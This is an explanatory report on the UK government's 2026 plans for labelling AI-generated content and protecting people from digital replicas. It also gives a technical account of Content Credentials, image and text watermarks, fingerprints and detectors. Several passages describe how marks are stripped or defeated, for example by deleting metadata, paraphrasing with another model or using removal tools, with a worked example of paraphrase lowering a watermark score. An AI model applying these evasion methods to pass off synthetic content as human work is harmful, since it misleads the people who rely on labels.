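# UK plans for labelling AI-generated content and protecting people from digital replicas

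## What the government announced in March 2026 and what has followed

Generative AI systems produce text, pictures, video and speech that people often cannot tell from human work. Some can also use a few recordings or photographs of a person to produce that person's voice or face saying and doing new things. Governments that address this tend to consider two responses. Labelling marks content as made by AI, with a sign that people can see or that only software can read. Protection against replicas gives people some legal power over AI copies of their own voice and appearance. As of early December 2026, the United Kingdom has no general duty to label AI-generated content and no specific right against AI copies of a person, though older laws cover some cases.

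On 18 March 2026, Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, published a report on copyright and AI together with a written statement to Parliament. In them, the government promised work on both labelling AI-generated content and protecting people from digital replicas. Neither document was a law or a draft law. Both came out of a separate dispute over whether AI companies may train their models on copyright works without permission.

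### The copyright consultation behind the two plans

On 17 December 2024 the government opened a consultation on copyright and AI. It set out four options: leave the law unchanged, require a licence in every case, create a broad exception for data mining (the automated analysis of large amounts of material, which includes AI training), or create such an exception but let copyright owners opt out, with some transparency measures. The government preferred the last option, but most respondents rejected it. The creative industries thought an opt-out was impractical and feared for the value of their work, while some AI and research respondents objected because other countries' rules were looser.

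The consultation closed on 25 February 2025 with 11,520 responses, 10,110 through an online form and 1,410 by email. These figures come from the UK Government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026; "the March report"), which Kendall published a year later. Officials read every response individually. Most came from rights holders and the creative industries, and many repeated or built on template letters that interested organisations had circulated. The total is therefore better evidence of how well the creative sector organised than of what the British public thinks about AI, and the same caution applies to the consultation's findings on labels and replicas.

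While the consultation was open, the Data (Use and Access) Bill was going through both Houses of Parliament, and copyright and AI became one of the main subjects of debate. Section 135 of the resulting Act required the government to publish an economic impact assessment, and section 136 required it to publish a report on the use of copyright works in developing AI systems. Section 136(3) lists themes for that report, including transparency about the outputs of AI systems, which covers labelling. Digital replicas are not on the list, but the government covered them because the consultation had asked about them. In a progress statement that UK Parliament published in December 2025, ministers had said they would do so.

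Labelling therefore had a statutory basis that replicas lacked, but the difference matters less than it might seem, because the Act required the government to publish documents, not to make reforms. It published them on 18 March 2026, the deadline it had set itself. That met the requirements of the two sections, so everything since then has depended on ministers' promises.

### What the March statement promised

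In her written statement, *Copyright and AI Progress* (UK Parliament, 2026), Kendall confirmed that the government no longer had a preferred option on AI training and named four areas for further work. Two directly concern copyright owners: a review of the tools that let creators control how others use their work online, and a working group on whether government should help small and independent creative organisations license their work. The other two are digital replicas and the labelling of AI-generated content.

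Kendall wrote that copying someone's likeness without permission can be harmful, and that the government would launch a consultation "in the summer" on how to address the harms "while protecting legitimate innovation". She did not propose a new right. In the March report, the government went further and promised to consider whether "a new digital replica or personality right" would be beneficial, but it did not commit to introducing either. A personality right is a general legal right to control the use of one's name, image, voice or other marks of identity. A digital replica right would be narrower, covering only realistic imitations made by AI or similar technology.

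Kendall promised a taskforce to advise ministers on "best practice for labelling AI-generated content" and produce an interim report in the autumn. She did not give a date for a final report, name the taskforce's members or indicate what the government would do with its proposals.

The March statement refers to "best practice", which is voluntary, so a company that ignores it breaks no law. The statement doesn't mention requiring anything. Many people will have got a stronger impression from the news that week. Reuters' *UK to examine labelling AI content among wider copyright reforms* (2026) reported that Britain "plans to consider requiring labels on AI-generated content". That wording is hedged, and a government that has asked for proposals might go on to consider making labels compulsory.

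The overview of the March report supports the same reading. On transparency about training data, the government wrote that its work on best practice would inform any future legislation. On labelling, it proposed to explore best practice with industry, monitor other countries and help develop common international solutions, but did not mention legislation. The omission may be accidental, but it fits how other readers have taken the government's position. The law firm RPC, summarising a government research briefing in *UK government publishes research briefing into labelling of GenAI content*, reported that there was no current legal duty to label and that it was uncertain whether legislation would ever impose one.

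The government's work on digital replicas concerns the general public as well as performers, though it can look like a measure for performers because it is part of a copyright programme and actors have led the campaigning for it. Kendall referred to "someone's likeness", and the March report named "artists and the general public" as the people at risk. The consultation was also broad from the start. *Performing Arts* (Narayan, 2025), a written answer by the AI minister Kanishka Narayan, described it as asking how well existing law serves "individuals, including performers". These statements don't settle who would eventually be protected. Respondents disagreed about that, and the government could still legislate for a narrower group than the consultation considered.

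### The basic terms

Four terms recur in these documents, and they overlap enough to cause trouble.

A *digital replica* is an AI-made imitation of a real person's voice or appearance, made with or without that person's consent. A synthetic copy of an actor's voice is a digital replica whether the actor licensed it to an audiobook publisher or a stranger made it from the actor's old interviews. Kendall could therefore describe replicas as both a powerful tool for the creative industries and a source of harm.

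A *deepfake* is an image, video or recording made or altered with AI that could pass as real. People mostly use the word for deceptive or abusive cases, such as a fabricated video of a chancellor announcing that the banks will close tomorrow. That video is also a digital replica, because it copies a real person. A fake photograph of Parliament on fire is a deepfake but doesn't copy a person, so a law on replicas would not cover it, though a labelling rule might.

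*Wholly AI-generated content* involves no human creative work beyond the prompt, as when someone types "a fox in a raincoat, watercolour" and posts the result. *AI-assisted content* is human work in which AI served as a tool, such as a wedding photo from which the photographer used AI to remove a passer-by. Many cases fall between the two, such as a novel whose author has a chatbot draft each chapter and then rewrites half of it.

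Whether a picture is wholly AI-generated or AI-assisted could determine both whether it needs a label and whether anyone owns the copyright in it. Respondents to the consultation broadly wanted firmer labelling rules for wholly AI-generated content than for AI-assisted content. In the same March report, the government also proposed ending the copyright protection, in place since 1988, for works a computer generates without a human author, while keeping copyright for works made with AI assistance.

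### May to September: a response, a new government and a missed summer

In May, the government responded to the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's report on AI, copyright and the creative industries. The committee wanted much firmer action on both labelling and replicas. According to Slaughter and May's *UK government responses to House of Lords report on copyright and AI*, it had asked for legislation requiring labels on wholly AI-generated content. The government again offered its taskforce, and said it would work with experts to encourage tools that the market was already developing. On replicas, the committee had stressed that UK law gives people no clear right to stop imitations of their face or voice. Ministers agreed that the law was out of date, promised again to consult, and said they would look at the specific rights that other countries were creating.

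That last summary comes from *Committee publishes government response to AI and copyright report* (2026), by the Society for Computers and Law (SCL), a British association for technology lawyers. The same article contains the only published claim that the labelling taskforce exists, saying the government "has also set up" one. This is probably a slip. The law firm Wiggin, in *AI copyright and the creative industries government responds to committee report*, and Slaughter and May both write about the taskforce in the future tense. Stronger evidence comes from a written answer that the responsible minister gave Parliament on 22 May, the day SCL's article appeared. In that answer, *Artificial Intelligence*, Narayan (2026) wrote that the government "has committed to establishing" a taskforce. The minister would surely have mentioned a taskforce that was already working. Narayan also repeated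 both dates, summer for the consultation and autumn for the interim report.

Andy Burnham became prime minister over the summer, and the reorganisation that followed split up responsibility for copyright and AI, which in March had belonged to Kendall's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. By late August there was a Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, and the culture department under Lisa Nandy had added "Digital" to its title. Narayan was promoted to attend Cabinet and lead a new AI Taskforce, which the government announced in *AI to power change at the heart of government*. This taskforce is separate from the labelling taskforce, reports to the prime minister, and deals with AI strategy, growth and public services. Its chair is Lord Vallance, a former chief scientific adviser whose previous ministerial post ended on 22 July 2026, according to Government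 Technology's *Lord Vallance appointed chair of AI Taskforce*.

On 27 August, the new business department gave the first sign of where the work on labels and replicas stood, in its response to Phelan's petition, *Protect creators' rights*. The petition, for a legal duty on AI firms to disclose their training data, had passed 10,000 signatures, the number that requires a government response. Near the end of the response, the department says the government is continuing this work, and it links back to the March statement without giving any dates. Summer was then due to end within days by the meteorological calendar, or within weeks by the astronomical one.

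On 1 September the government said again that it would consult on replicas, a few days after a group of actors had called for a law against voice cloning (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK govt to consult on AI digital replicas*, for the regulatory news service MLex). The consultation was already overdue, so this was not really progress, but it did confirm that the new ministers had kept the commitment.

That commitment began to look slightly less secure nine days later, on 10 September, when Louise Haigh, one of the most senior ministers in the new Cabinet, announced that the government would stop holding needless consultations, which she blamed for slow delivery. Departments were now to consult only where a statute requires it, where not consulting would be conspicuously unfair, or where ministers see a good case for a formal consultation. No statute requires a consultation on digital replicas, so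 it would have to meet one of the other two conditions.

It might be possible to hold ministers to the March promise in court, but it would be hard. Kumar-Banerjee (2026) explains in *Policy Squared?*, an article for the Constitution Society, that English law has no general duty to consult. A promise can create one if it is "clear, unambiguous and devoid of any relevant qualification", but only in the narrow range of cases where breaking it would amount to an abuse of power. Kendall's sentence on replicas is about as clear as ministerial promises get, but a judge would probably distinguish a late consultation from an abandoned one. The case is much weaker on labelling, because Kendall promised a taskforce and nobody undertook to consult the public.

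Backbench MPs had meanwhile begun to propose their own rules. Chi Onwurah, a Labour MP, planned to introduce a bill on 9 September under the ten-minute rule, a procedure that gives a backbencher ten minutes to make the case for a new law and seldom leads to one. The bill, outlined in Onwurah's short briefing *Personal Data (Digital Twin)*, would ban creating a "digital twin" of anyone without their explicit consent. Onwurah's provisional definition is much broader than what the government means by a replica. It covers deepfakes and likenesses, as well as the behavioural models that platforms build from people's clicks and purchases to predict what they will do next. Children under 13 could not give consent, and some uses, such as educational research, would be exempt. The bill is not government policy, and it is relevant here mainly because the scope of the government's consultation is still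 undecided.

### October: the committee chair's letter

On 13 October, Dame Caroline Dinenage, who chairs the Commons committee that scrutinises the culture department, wrote to Ian Murray, the minister for creative industries, media and online safety. Her letter, published as the House of Commons' *AI and copyright* (2026), opens with the reorganisation. She noted that the culture department had said it would work with other departments on AI and copyright, but that it was still unclear which minister and department led.

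Dinenage then asked six questions and requested answers by 30 October. She asked who was now responsible, and when the government expected to launch the replica consultation, "originally scheduled for summer 2026". She also asked what progress there had been "in establishing a taskforce" on labels, and whether ministers still expected an interim report that autumn. The remaining questions were about creators' interests in the government's AI strategy, support for collective licensing, and the promised review of creators' controls.

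Seven months after the March statement, Dinenage was asking whether anyone had set up the taskforce. This suggests that it may not have been set up, because a select committee chair is well placed to hear about a new government taskforce in the committee's own field. The letter also shows that the consultation had missed its summer date.

No reply from Murray was publicly known by 5 December 2026, five weeks after the deadline. One may exist, since ministers often answer committees late and committees do not always publish answers at once. Without it, it is only partly clear who is in charge. The culture department has been speaking publicly about the consultation on replicas and seems to have taken it on. The last department on record as responsible for labels is the business department, based on half a sentence in its August reply to the petition. Dinenage's committee scrutinises the culture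 department, while a separate committee, whose report *Guardrails for growth* (2026) came out in November, scrutinises the business department.

### The position in December 2026

The public record contains no announcement that the labelling taskforce has been created, no list of members, no terms of reference and no interim report. On 22 May, Narayan answered that the government had committed to establishing the taskforce, which is the last confirmed position on it. The last sign of any labelling work is the petition reply of 27 August. A group may be meeting privately, but Kendall had said that the interim report would be published, and it was due in autumn, which ends on 21 December at the latest.

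Another consultation suggests that labelling has become a lower priority. Between March and May the government consulted on children's lives online and received more than 116,000 responses, 14,000 of them from children and young people. *The UK Government Asked 14,000 Children About AI. It Ignored Their Answer* (Illingworth, 2026) reports that young people at the accompanying events asked for compulsory labels on AI content more often than for anything else. Illingworth searched the government's response, published on 7 August, and found no mention of labelling, watermarks or provenance. The transcript of a House of Lords debate in October on AI and children contained no mention of them either. This is weak evidence, since officials may simply have regarded labels as another team's responsibility. Even so, the government missed an obvious opportunity to tell young people that a taskforce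 was coming.

The replica consultation is further along. On 30 November Equity, the performers' union, published an open letter from Judi Dench, Cate Blanchett and other actors in favour of personality rights. Euronews' *Judi Dench and Cate Blanchett among actors urging UK government* (2026) and many other outlets covered the letter. Inquisitr's *Ian McKellen and Kate Winslet sign letter seeking AI replica rights* (2026) reports that the culture department responded by saying a consultation on digital replicas would begin before the end of the year. Inquisitr produces its stories with AI tools, but a Russian-language Israeli site gives the same timetable in NEWSru.co.il's *Бланшетт, Уинслет и другие звезды призвали власти Великобритании защитить людей от дипфейков* (2026). The two reports are not independent, since both drew on The Guardian's coverage.

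That statement of 30 November is the last confirmed position, and there was no sign of a launch in the five days after it. On 2 December the Ministry of Justice issued a separate call for evidence on degrading and misogynistic behaviour online (*Call for evidence launched into online image abuse*, 2026). It overlaps with the subject of abusive deepfakes, but it focuses on protecting women and girls from abuse and does not replace the consultation that Kendall promised.

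### The steps between each plan and a binding rule

For replicas, the government must first open the consultation and give people time to respond. The 2024–25 consultation ran for ten weeks. Officials must then read the responses, and ministers must settle the questions left open by the earlier round, above all what form protection should take and whom it should cover. If ministers want to create a new right, they will need a new law, as John Enser, a media lawyer at CMS, said of performers in Inquisitr's report. The government would have to draft a bill, find parliamentary time for it and get it through both Houses. The Act may not take effect immediately after royal assent.

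Almost thirteen months passed between the close of the earlier consultation and the March report, in which the government decided to consider the issue further. If the replica consultation opens in late December 2026 and moves at the same pace, the government will respond in about spring 2028, with any bill still to come. The process may be faster this time, because replicas are a narrower and less contentious subject than AI training, and officials already have one set of responses on it from 2025. A minister could also save several months by publishing a draft bill alongside the consultation.

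Labelling has more steps to go through, and ministers have not committed to all of them. Someone must first take responsibility for the taskforce, appoint its members and set their remit. An interim report comes next, then presumably a final one, after which the government can adopt the proposals as guidance, in the form of a voluntary code for companies. Kendall promised nothing beyond that. Making labelling compulsory would require a separate decision to legislate, which no minister has announced. Ministers would have to specify which content needs a label and whether the duty falls on the AI developer, the platform or the person who posts. They would also need a regulator with the power to penalise those who leave the label off, and either a new bill or an existing Act that lets them make such rules by regulation.

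## How AI-generated content is labelled and how labels are lost

A labelling taskforce will have to base its recommendations on the few techniques that already exist. These labels work fairly well on unaltered files, but most problems start when people share the files.

Suppose someone in Leeds asks ChatGPT for a photorealistic picture of the city's railway station under a metre of floodwater, downloads it and posts it on Instagram. Another user takes a screenshot and sends it to a family group chat, where an uncle wonders whether to cancel a train journey.

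### What the generator attaches to the picture

The simplest label is a visible mark, such as a logo in the corner or the words "made with AI", which people can read without software. It is weak evidence, because anyone can crop out a corner logo or paste one onto a genuine photograph. The flood picture probably has no visible mark, since OpenAI leaves it to users to ask ChatGPT for one.

The picture does carry Content Credentials, a form of *provenance metadata*. This is information attached to a file that records where it came from and how it has changed. Content Credentials follow an open standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group. The group has hundreds of members, including Sony, Nikon, the Associated Press, Google, Meta and OpenAI, according to the Washington Post.

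To make a credential, the generator computes a *hash* of the image, a short string of characters derived from the data in the file. Changing a single pixel produces a different hash. The generator then writes a record containing the hash, the name of the tool, the date and other details, and signs it with a secret cryptographic key. It adds a certificate, in which an outside body vouches that the key belongs to OpenAI, and stores the signed record and certificate in the file.

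The viewer's software checks whether the certificate comes from a trusted issuer, whether the signature matches the key in the certificate, and whether a new hash of the image matches the one in the record. An editing program that supports the standard can add a new signed entry pointing to the old one, so the file builds up a history.

A valid credential shows that the holder of OpenAI's key signed this exact file and that nobody has altered it since. It doesn't show that the picture is accurate or who typed the prompt. Cameras and photo editors use the same standard, so having a credential doesn't mean a picture came from AI, and the viewer has to read the record itself. "Tamper-evident" would be a more exact description of the metadata than the Post's "tamperproof", because nobody can rewrite the record undetected without the key, but anyone can delete it. The picture then looks like any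 file that never had a record.

ChatGPT's images also carry an invisible *watermark*, a signal in the content itself. The watermark is SynthID, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2023 and OpenAI added to images in May 2026, according to Rijo's *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (2026). In an image, a watermark of this type shifts many pixel values by amounts too small to notice, in a pattern that a matching detector can recognise. In audio, the signal goes into the waveform. Each frame of a video carries a mark, and the soundtrack carries a separate one, so Google's checker can find a watermark in ten seconds of a clip's audio and none in its pictures, as PPC Land explains.

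A watermark carries less information than a credential. If OpenAI's checker finds a watermark, the company takes it to mean that the content was "generated by, or exported from" its tools. So a genuine photograph that someone ran through ChatGPT to straighten the horizon could give the same result as an invented image.

A *fingerprint* is a compact summary of what an image looks like, which the generator computes and stores in the company's own database without changing the image. Unlike the hash in a credential, it stays nearly the same after small changes to the image, so the company can check a suspicious image against its records for a close match. A match shows that its system earlier produced an almost identical image. The method finds copies of a particular image, but recognising a new image of the same person requires face matching. The company also has to keep a record of everything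 its customers make, and outsiders can't search the database without its permission. The UK government's March report lists digital fingerprints among the labels embedded in content, but engineers generally use the term for this external record.

Microsoft researchers have suggested using fingerprints to restore credentials that a platform has removed. Software could look up a picture's fingerprint and reattach the signed record. This account of their early-2026 report comes from The Machine Herald (2026), a site whose articles are written by an AI model, so the details may be unreliable.

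### What survives a screenshot, compression or an upload

The four techniques fail in different places. The table gives the usual outcome for each.

| | Screenshot | Compression or resizing | Upload to a platform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible mark | Stays unless someone crops it | Stays, perhaps blurred | Stays |
| Content Credentials | Lost, because the screenshot is a new file | Lost or broken, unless the software signs a new record | Often lost, because many platforms strip metadata |
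| Invisible watermark | Usually stays | Survives moderate changes, may fail after heavy ones | Usually stays |
| Generator's fingerprint | Usually still matches | Usually still matches, unless the picture changes a lot | Usually still matches |

Credentials are the most informative of these and the easiest to lose. OpenAI says that uploading, downloading, resizing, taking a screenshot or changing the file format can all remove or break them. This can happen without bad intent. Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, found that saving an AI-generated video on a laptop before posting it elsewhere stripped the metadata that many services rely on.

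The credential has gone by the time the flood picture reaches the family chat, but the watermark may still be there. Google says its SynthID watermark stays detectable through "a range of transformations" (Google's *SynthID Detector*), and independent tests suggest that this is often true, with some exceptions. EBU Spotlight (2026), the European Broadcasting Union's verification service, found that SynthID missed an AI image after somebody photographed it on a screen. It also cites a July 2026 Reuters analysis in which Meta's checker for its own watermark failed to recognise some of Meta's images after cropping. Meta replied that the tool was a preview and that heavy cropping could destroy the signal.

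In August 2026, Indicator ran 243 tests on the tools that AI companies provide for checking their own output. Seven of the companies had no dedicated public tool. Of the others, only one had a tool that recognised every image from the company's own generator, a poor result given that each tool only had to find its maker's own marks. These are all spot checks by journalists, so they show that everyday handling defeats some watermarks some of the time, but they don't give a reliable failure rate for any of them.

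People can also remove marks on purpose by deleting the metadata, distorting the content until the signal fades, or having a second AI model redraw it. Tools advertised as removing SynthID are already in circulation. *Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026) cites a theoretical result suggesting that an attacker who can generate rewrites and judge their quality can remove any watermark that leaves quality intact. In practice, someone determined to deceive can more easily use a generator that never adds a mark.

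Someone who receives a screenshot of a flood in a group chat can upload it to OpenAI's public checker, which accepts images, audio files and PDFs. If the checker finds a SynthID watermark, the picture very probably came from an AI tool. A negative result tells them very little, because the picture could be real, could have lost its watermark, or could have come from another company's generator. Google's marks need a separate check, available through Gemini, Search and Chrome (Google DeepMind, *Google SynthID*), and Meta and TikTok have their own tools. Few people will use all four companies' tools to check one picture.

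### How often platforms show the label

It would help if Instagram checked the picture and put a notice under it. The large platforms have promised to do this, and several audits have tested whether they do.

In 2025 The Washington Post made a video with Sora, OpenAI's video generator, and posted it on eight platforms. Only YouTube disclosed that it was AI-generated, and the notice was hard to find, according to a summary of the test in *Platform Transparency Falters*. The test used only one video, but a much larger audit that October had similar results. Over three weeks, Indicator published 516 posts containing AI-generated images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms labelled 169 of them, about a third. Pinterest labelled the largest share of its posts, 55%. Google and Meta regularly failed to label material from their own generators, and TikTok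 labelled only videos made with its in-app tool.

Indicator repeated the exercise in March 2026 with more than 200 images and videos made with Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. LinkedIn and Pinterest now labelled 67%, YouTube roughly half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images, or 14%, and was the only platform that had not improved since October. At that rate, the flood picture would most likely have appeared on Instagram without a label even before anyone took a screenshot of it.

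These pictures should have been easy to label, because they came from large companies that publicly support marking. Platforms were not responsible for every failure, however. Indicator found that Meta did not seem to be adding Content Credentials to images and videos from its own meta.ai service, even though Meta sits on C2PA's steering committee. In other cases, the platform had the data but did not show it to users. Andy Parsons, who leads Adobe's work on content authenticity, told Indicator in 2025 that many platforms read C2PA data but sometimes use it only internally.

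The problem therefore seems to be more about priorities than engineering, at least for files that arrive with their credentials intact. Brendan Quinn, who runs the International Press Telecommunications Council, a standards body for news, said that platforms have the talent to implement C2PA "tomorrow" and lack only the will. This is probably a little unfair, since platforms also have to decide what to do with files that have lost their credentials. But most of these companies improved in only five months, between October and March, which suggests that they could have done better earlier. Even when viewers see a label, they may draw the wrong conclusion from it.

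### Watermarks in text

A text watermark has to go into the choice of words, because text has no pixels to adjust and anyone can copy it without the file it came in. A language model writes one *token* (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability and picks one partly at random. Where several tokens would work equally well, a secret key can influence the pick without a reader noticing.

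Kirchenbauer and colleagues published the best-known scheme in 2023, and *BiMark* (2025) restates it. Before each draw, the key splits the vocabulary into a green list and a red list, and the split changes with the text that comes just before. The model then raises the chances of the green tokens a little. Someone who has the key can later reconstruct the lists and count the green tokens in a passage. In unmarked text this count behaves like the number of heads in a series of coin tosses. It follows a binomial distribution, as *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024) sets out. The detector measures how far the count lies above what chance would produce:

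z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

Here T is the number of tokens in the passage, g is the number of green ones, and γ (gamma) is the share of the vocabulary on the green list. Unmarked text should contain about γT green tokens. The square root is the standard deviation, the typical size of random variation around that figure, so z is how many standard deviations g is above γT.

In a passage of 200 tokens with half the vocabulary on the green list (T = 200 and γ = 0.5), chance alone would give about 100 green tokens, with a standard deviation of √50, or about 7.1. If the detector counts 130, z = 30/7.1, or about 4.2. Fewer than one in 50,000 unmarked passages would score that high, so the result is strong evidence of the watermark.

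Suppose someone then has another model paraphrase the passage, and the new version, also 200 tokens long, has 108 green tokens. Then z = 8/7.1, or about 1.1. Roughly one unmarked passage in seven would score at least that high by chance, so a detector with a sensible threshold would not flag it. Only about half the replacement words were on the green list, as expected by chance. Some of the words that the paraphrase kept were also no longer green, because each list depends on the words before it, and those had changed.

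A longer passage would partly make up for this. If the proportion of green tokens stays at 54%, z grows with the square root of the length. A detector set to wrongly flag 1% of unmarked texts needs a z of about 2.3, which the paraphrased text would reach at around 850 tokens. Nemecek and colleagues say that neither side in the public argument over whether text watermarks are easy to remove tends to specify the text's length or the detector's threshold.

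Companies that mark text at scale now mostly use subtler methods. Anthropic's Claude models use a version of SynthID-Text, which Google has run in Gemini since 2024. SynthID-Text draws several candidate tokens from the model's ordinary probabilities, scores each one using the key and the preceding words, and chooses between them in a knockout tournament. The detector then averages the scores across the passage instead of counting green words. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) compares this to playing Monopoly with the digits of pi instead of dice. The moves look just as random to the players, but someone who knows pi can recognise the sequence afterwards.

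All of these schemes work only where the model has more than one good option for the next token. After "2 + 2 =" there is only one, so the key can't affect the output. Computer code and short factual answers offer few such choices, and if someone asks the model to correct only the punctuation in their essay, the watermark can appear only in a handful of commas. A translation carries the full watermark even if a person wrote every idea in it, because the model picks all the words. A text watermark is therefore evidence that the model was involved, but it provides little evidence of who the author was.

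Nemecek and colleagues tested the public version of SynthID-Text on two freely downloadable models, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. They generated answers to 500 open-ended questions with and without the watermark and set the detector to a 1% false-alarm rate. It detected 39% of watermarked passages at 200 tokens and 56 to 59% at 400. On code, it did barely better than guessing. The watermark had no measurable effect on the quality of prose. On 364 programming problems, it lowered correctness by about three percentage points on Llama and had no measurable effect on Gemma. In August 2026, users had complained that watermarking would ruin Claude's code. These results suggest that detecting the watermark in code is a bigger problem than any harm it does to the code, though they come from small models and a basic detector, and a company's own system may do better.

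### What has changed since OpenAI's answer to the government

In its response to the 2024–25 consultation, OpenAI said it had developed provenance tools for images, audio and video, but that "we have not found a solution that works for text". It said it knew of no accurate method that would still work after another model reworded the output. OpenAI had already built a text watermark and explained in 2024 why it would not release it.

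The EU's AI Act has required providers to mark generated content in machine-readable form since 2 August 2026, and OpenAI has now begun to deploy a text watermark as a result. On 5 October it announced the watermark, called textGrain, for ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex. *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect* (2026) describes it as a cross between the green-list approach and an older method that leaves the model's word probabilities unchanged. The design makes the model repeat itself less, but it also makes the watermark harder to detect.

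In OpenAI's own tests, reported by Rijo, the detector found the watermark in about 80% of 200-token passages on psychology and about 95% of 400-token ones, at a 1% false-alarm rate. It did substantially worse on mathematics. Changing a quarter of the words cut detection to 17%. A steep drop would be expected if the scheme ties each word choice to several preceding words. If it used the previous four, for instance, changing a quarter of the words at random would leave only about 24% of positions where the word and all four before it were intact.

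OpenAI had asked for accuracy and resistance to evasion. By its own figures, textGrain comes reasonably close to the accuracy it wanted on long passages of ordinary prose, though a false alarm on one unmarked text in a hundred is still a lot for a teacher marking essays. The watermark does not resist evasion. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* calls text watermarking and detection "early technologies with significant limitations". The objection OpenAI put to the British government still holds, but the company has gone ahead with the watermark.

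Whether AI-generated text in the UK carries a watermark depends partly on which company's model wrote it. OpenAI chose not to make its watermark a global default, so text that ChatGPT writes for someone in the UK is probably unmarked, although businesses anywhere that build on OpenAI's technology can turn the watermark on for some models. Anthropic applies its watermark worldwide because it had no lasting way to limit it by region. By early December 2026, Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* listed watermarks for its current models and many older ones.

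The recipient of either letter could not check it for a label. Anthropic's text detector is in private preview for regulators, journalists, researchers and certain other organisations. OpenAI opened its detector only to approved researchers and expert organisations, citing the risk of errors. In August a reply on Google's developer forum confirmed that there was no public tool for checking text from the hosted Gemini service. Each company also has its own key, so even someone with access to all three detectors would have to run the text through each one.

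Outsiders can't easily verify the companies' assurances either. The Next Web (2026) noted in August that Anthropic had published no false-alarm or miss rates. Nemecek and colleagues argue that this difficulty of checking is the main failing of the arrangement, more than any flaw in the mathematics. They point out that SynthID-Text as published contains nothing about the user, but that a company could identify customers by giving each a separate key, and no outside test would reveal this. Outside tests can look for signs of a watermark. *Watermark Claims Under Test* (2026), an audit of a commercial model, gives the model the same uncertain choice after many different lead-ins and checks whether certain preceding words always tilt the choice the same way. But a model may have such habits without a watermark, and the test cannot tell the two apart.

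### Detectors that need no label

Other detectors look for traces that AI tends to leave by accident, rather than deliberate marks. In text, these may be phrases that AI overuses or unusually predictable wording. In images and video, they may be statistical regularities that cameras don't produce. These tools are attractive because they can examine content from any generator, including one whose maker refuses to cooperate. But they depend on AI output differing from human work, and developers are constantly trying to narrow that difference.

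Classifiers that try to identify AI-generated text by its style have a mixed record. OpenAI withdrew its own in 2023 because of low accuracy. Nemecek and colleagues note that paraphrasing, or asking a model to change its style, can fool these tools. They also note that researchers have found the tools flag non-native English writers' work as AI-generated unusually often, because a limited vocabulary looks predictable. A watermark detector doesn't have that particular bias, because it looks for the effect of a key and ignores style.

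The New York Times' *These tools say they can spot AI fakes. Do they really work?* (2026) tested a range of detectors on pictures, video and audio, and found them better at recognising real images than fake ones. They did well on real videos, but some failed to detect AI-generated audio. Most missed AI alterations to genuine photographs. The White House posted an altered picture of a woman arrested in Minneapolis, for example, and most of the detectors classified it as real. This gap is serious because changing one detail of a real photograph is an obvious way to mislead people.

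Even a detector with low error rates can wrongly flag many items when most of what it scans is human work. Suppose a platform scans 1,000,000 items, of which 50,000 (5%) are AI-made, and its detector catches 90% of the AI items but wrongly flags 2% of the human ones. It would correctly flag 45,000 AI items and miss 5,000. It would also flag 19,000 of the 950,000 human items, so about 30% of the 64,000 flagged items would be human work. The share is this high because there are nineteen times as many human items as AI ones.

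The result depends heavily on what share of the items are AI-made. If only 1% were, the same detector would flag 28,800 items, and fewer than a third of those would be AI-made. If half were, about 98% of its flags would be right. A vendor's accuracy figure is therefore little help in judging a single flag without some idea of how common AI content is among the items being checked.

False alarms can also make up a large share of a watermark detector's flags when few texts are AI-generated, but a stricter threshold can prevent most of them. At OpenAI's settings for short passages, with 80% detection and 1% false alarms, about 81% of flags in the 5% example would be right. A green-list detector with a threshold of z ≥ 4 would wrongly flag only about 30 of the 950,000 human texts, but it would also miss many more of the AI-generated ones, especially short or edited passages.

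## Which content would be labelled and who would be responsible

Detectors are unreliable, so a labelling scheme depends on somebody adding a label. A UK scheme would have to define what requires a label, which could be any use of AI or only a realistic fake. It would also have to make somebody responsible. The candidates are the company that develops the AI tool, the person or business that publishes the result, and the platform that carries it.

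The AI company, the person who posts a picture and the platform each know different things about it. OpenAI can mark every picture that ChatGPT makes, but it doesn't know whether a customer wants a picture of Leeds station flooded for a novel or for a hoax. The person who posts the picture knows, but a hoaxer won't admit it. Instagram can show viewers a notice, but it often can't tell how the picture was made.

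### What respondents told the government

According to the UK government's March report, the vast majority of respondents who answered the labelling questions in the 2024–25 consultation wanted labels on wholly AI-generated content. The government did not publish a percentage. These respondents thought labels would reduce the harm from deepfakes and misinformation, build trust, and help people decide how to treat what they see.

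Respondents disagreed much more about AI-assisted work. A few wanted a label on any finished work with some generative AI in it, while others wanted looser or optional rules for human work edited with AI.

Adobe, which makes Photoshop, supported automatic labels on wholly AI-generated content but said that companies selling AI editing services should only have to give users the tools to attach a label themselves. It argued that an automatic label on every edited picture would confuse people and devalue the creator's work by implying that AI had made all of it. Adobe has a commercial interest, because its customers' pictures would carry those labels. But the Association of Photographers, which represents people who buy such tools, made much the same argument. It added that some tools and contract terms already fail to distinguish editing from generation, so a photographer who retouches with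 AI can appear to have generated the whole picture.

A rule based on how much AI someone used could miss small edits that are badly misleading. Removing a police officer from a photo of a riot takes the same tool and the same few seconds as removing a passer-by from a wedding photo.

Pact, which represents film and television producers, wanted labels only "where there is a tangible risk of harm", such as deepfakes. It said it would be impractical to label every scene in which AI had changed a background colour or an actor's appearance. Under this test, the riot photo would need a label but the wedding photo would not. However, if publishers judge the risk, the people most likely to cause harm would be deciding whether to label their own work.

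The Creators Rights Alliance took the opposite view, that "all work should be labelled", and wanted AI developers to add metadata and watermarks automatically when the content is made, so that nobody would have to judge which work needs a label. This could still address the photographers' main fear, a notice that makes their work look machine-made, because a hidden record could state accurately that a person took the photo and used AI to edit it. The conflict would return if a platform read that record and displayed only "AI".

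Most respondents, especially in the creative industries, also wanted some form of regulation, and blamed its absence for the current patchwork of company policies. Several wanted voluntary practice developed with industry first, and regulation only if companies didn't adopt it. AI Governance Limited, for example, suggested education and pressure for industry standards, and said regulation would be appropriate "if this did not work".

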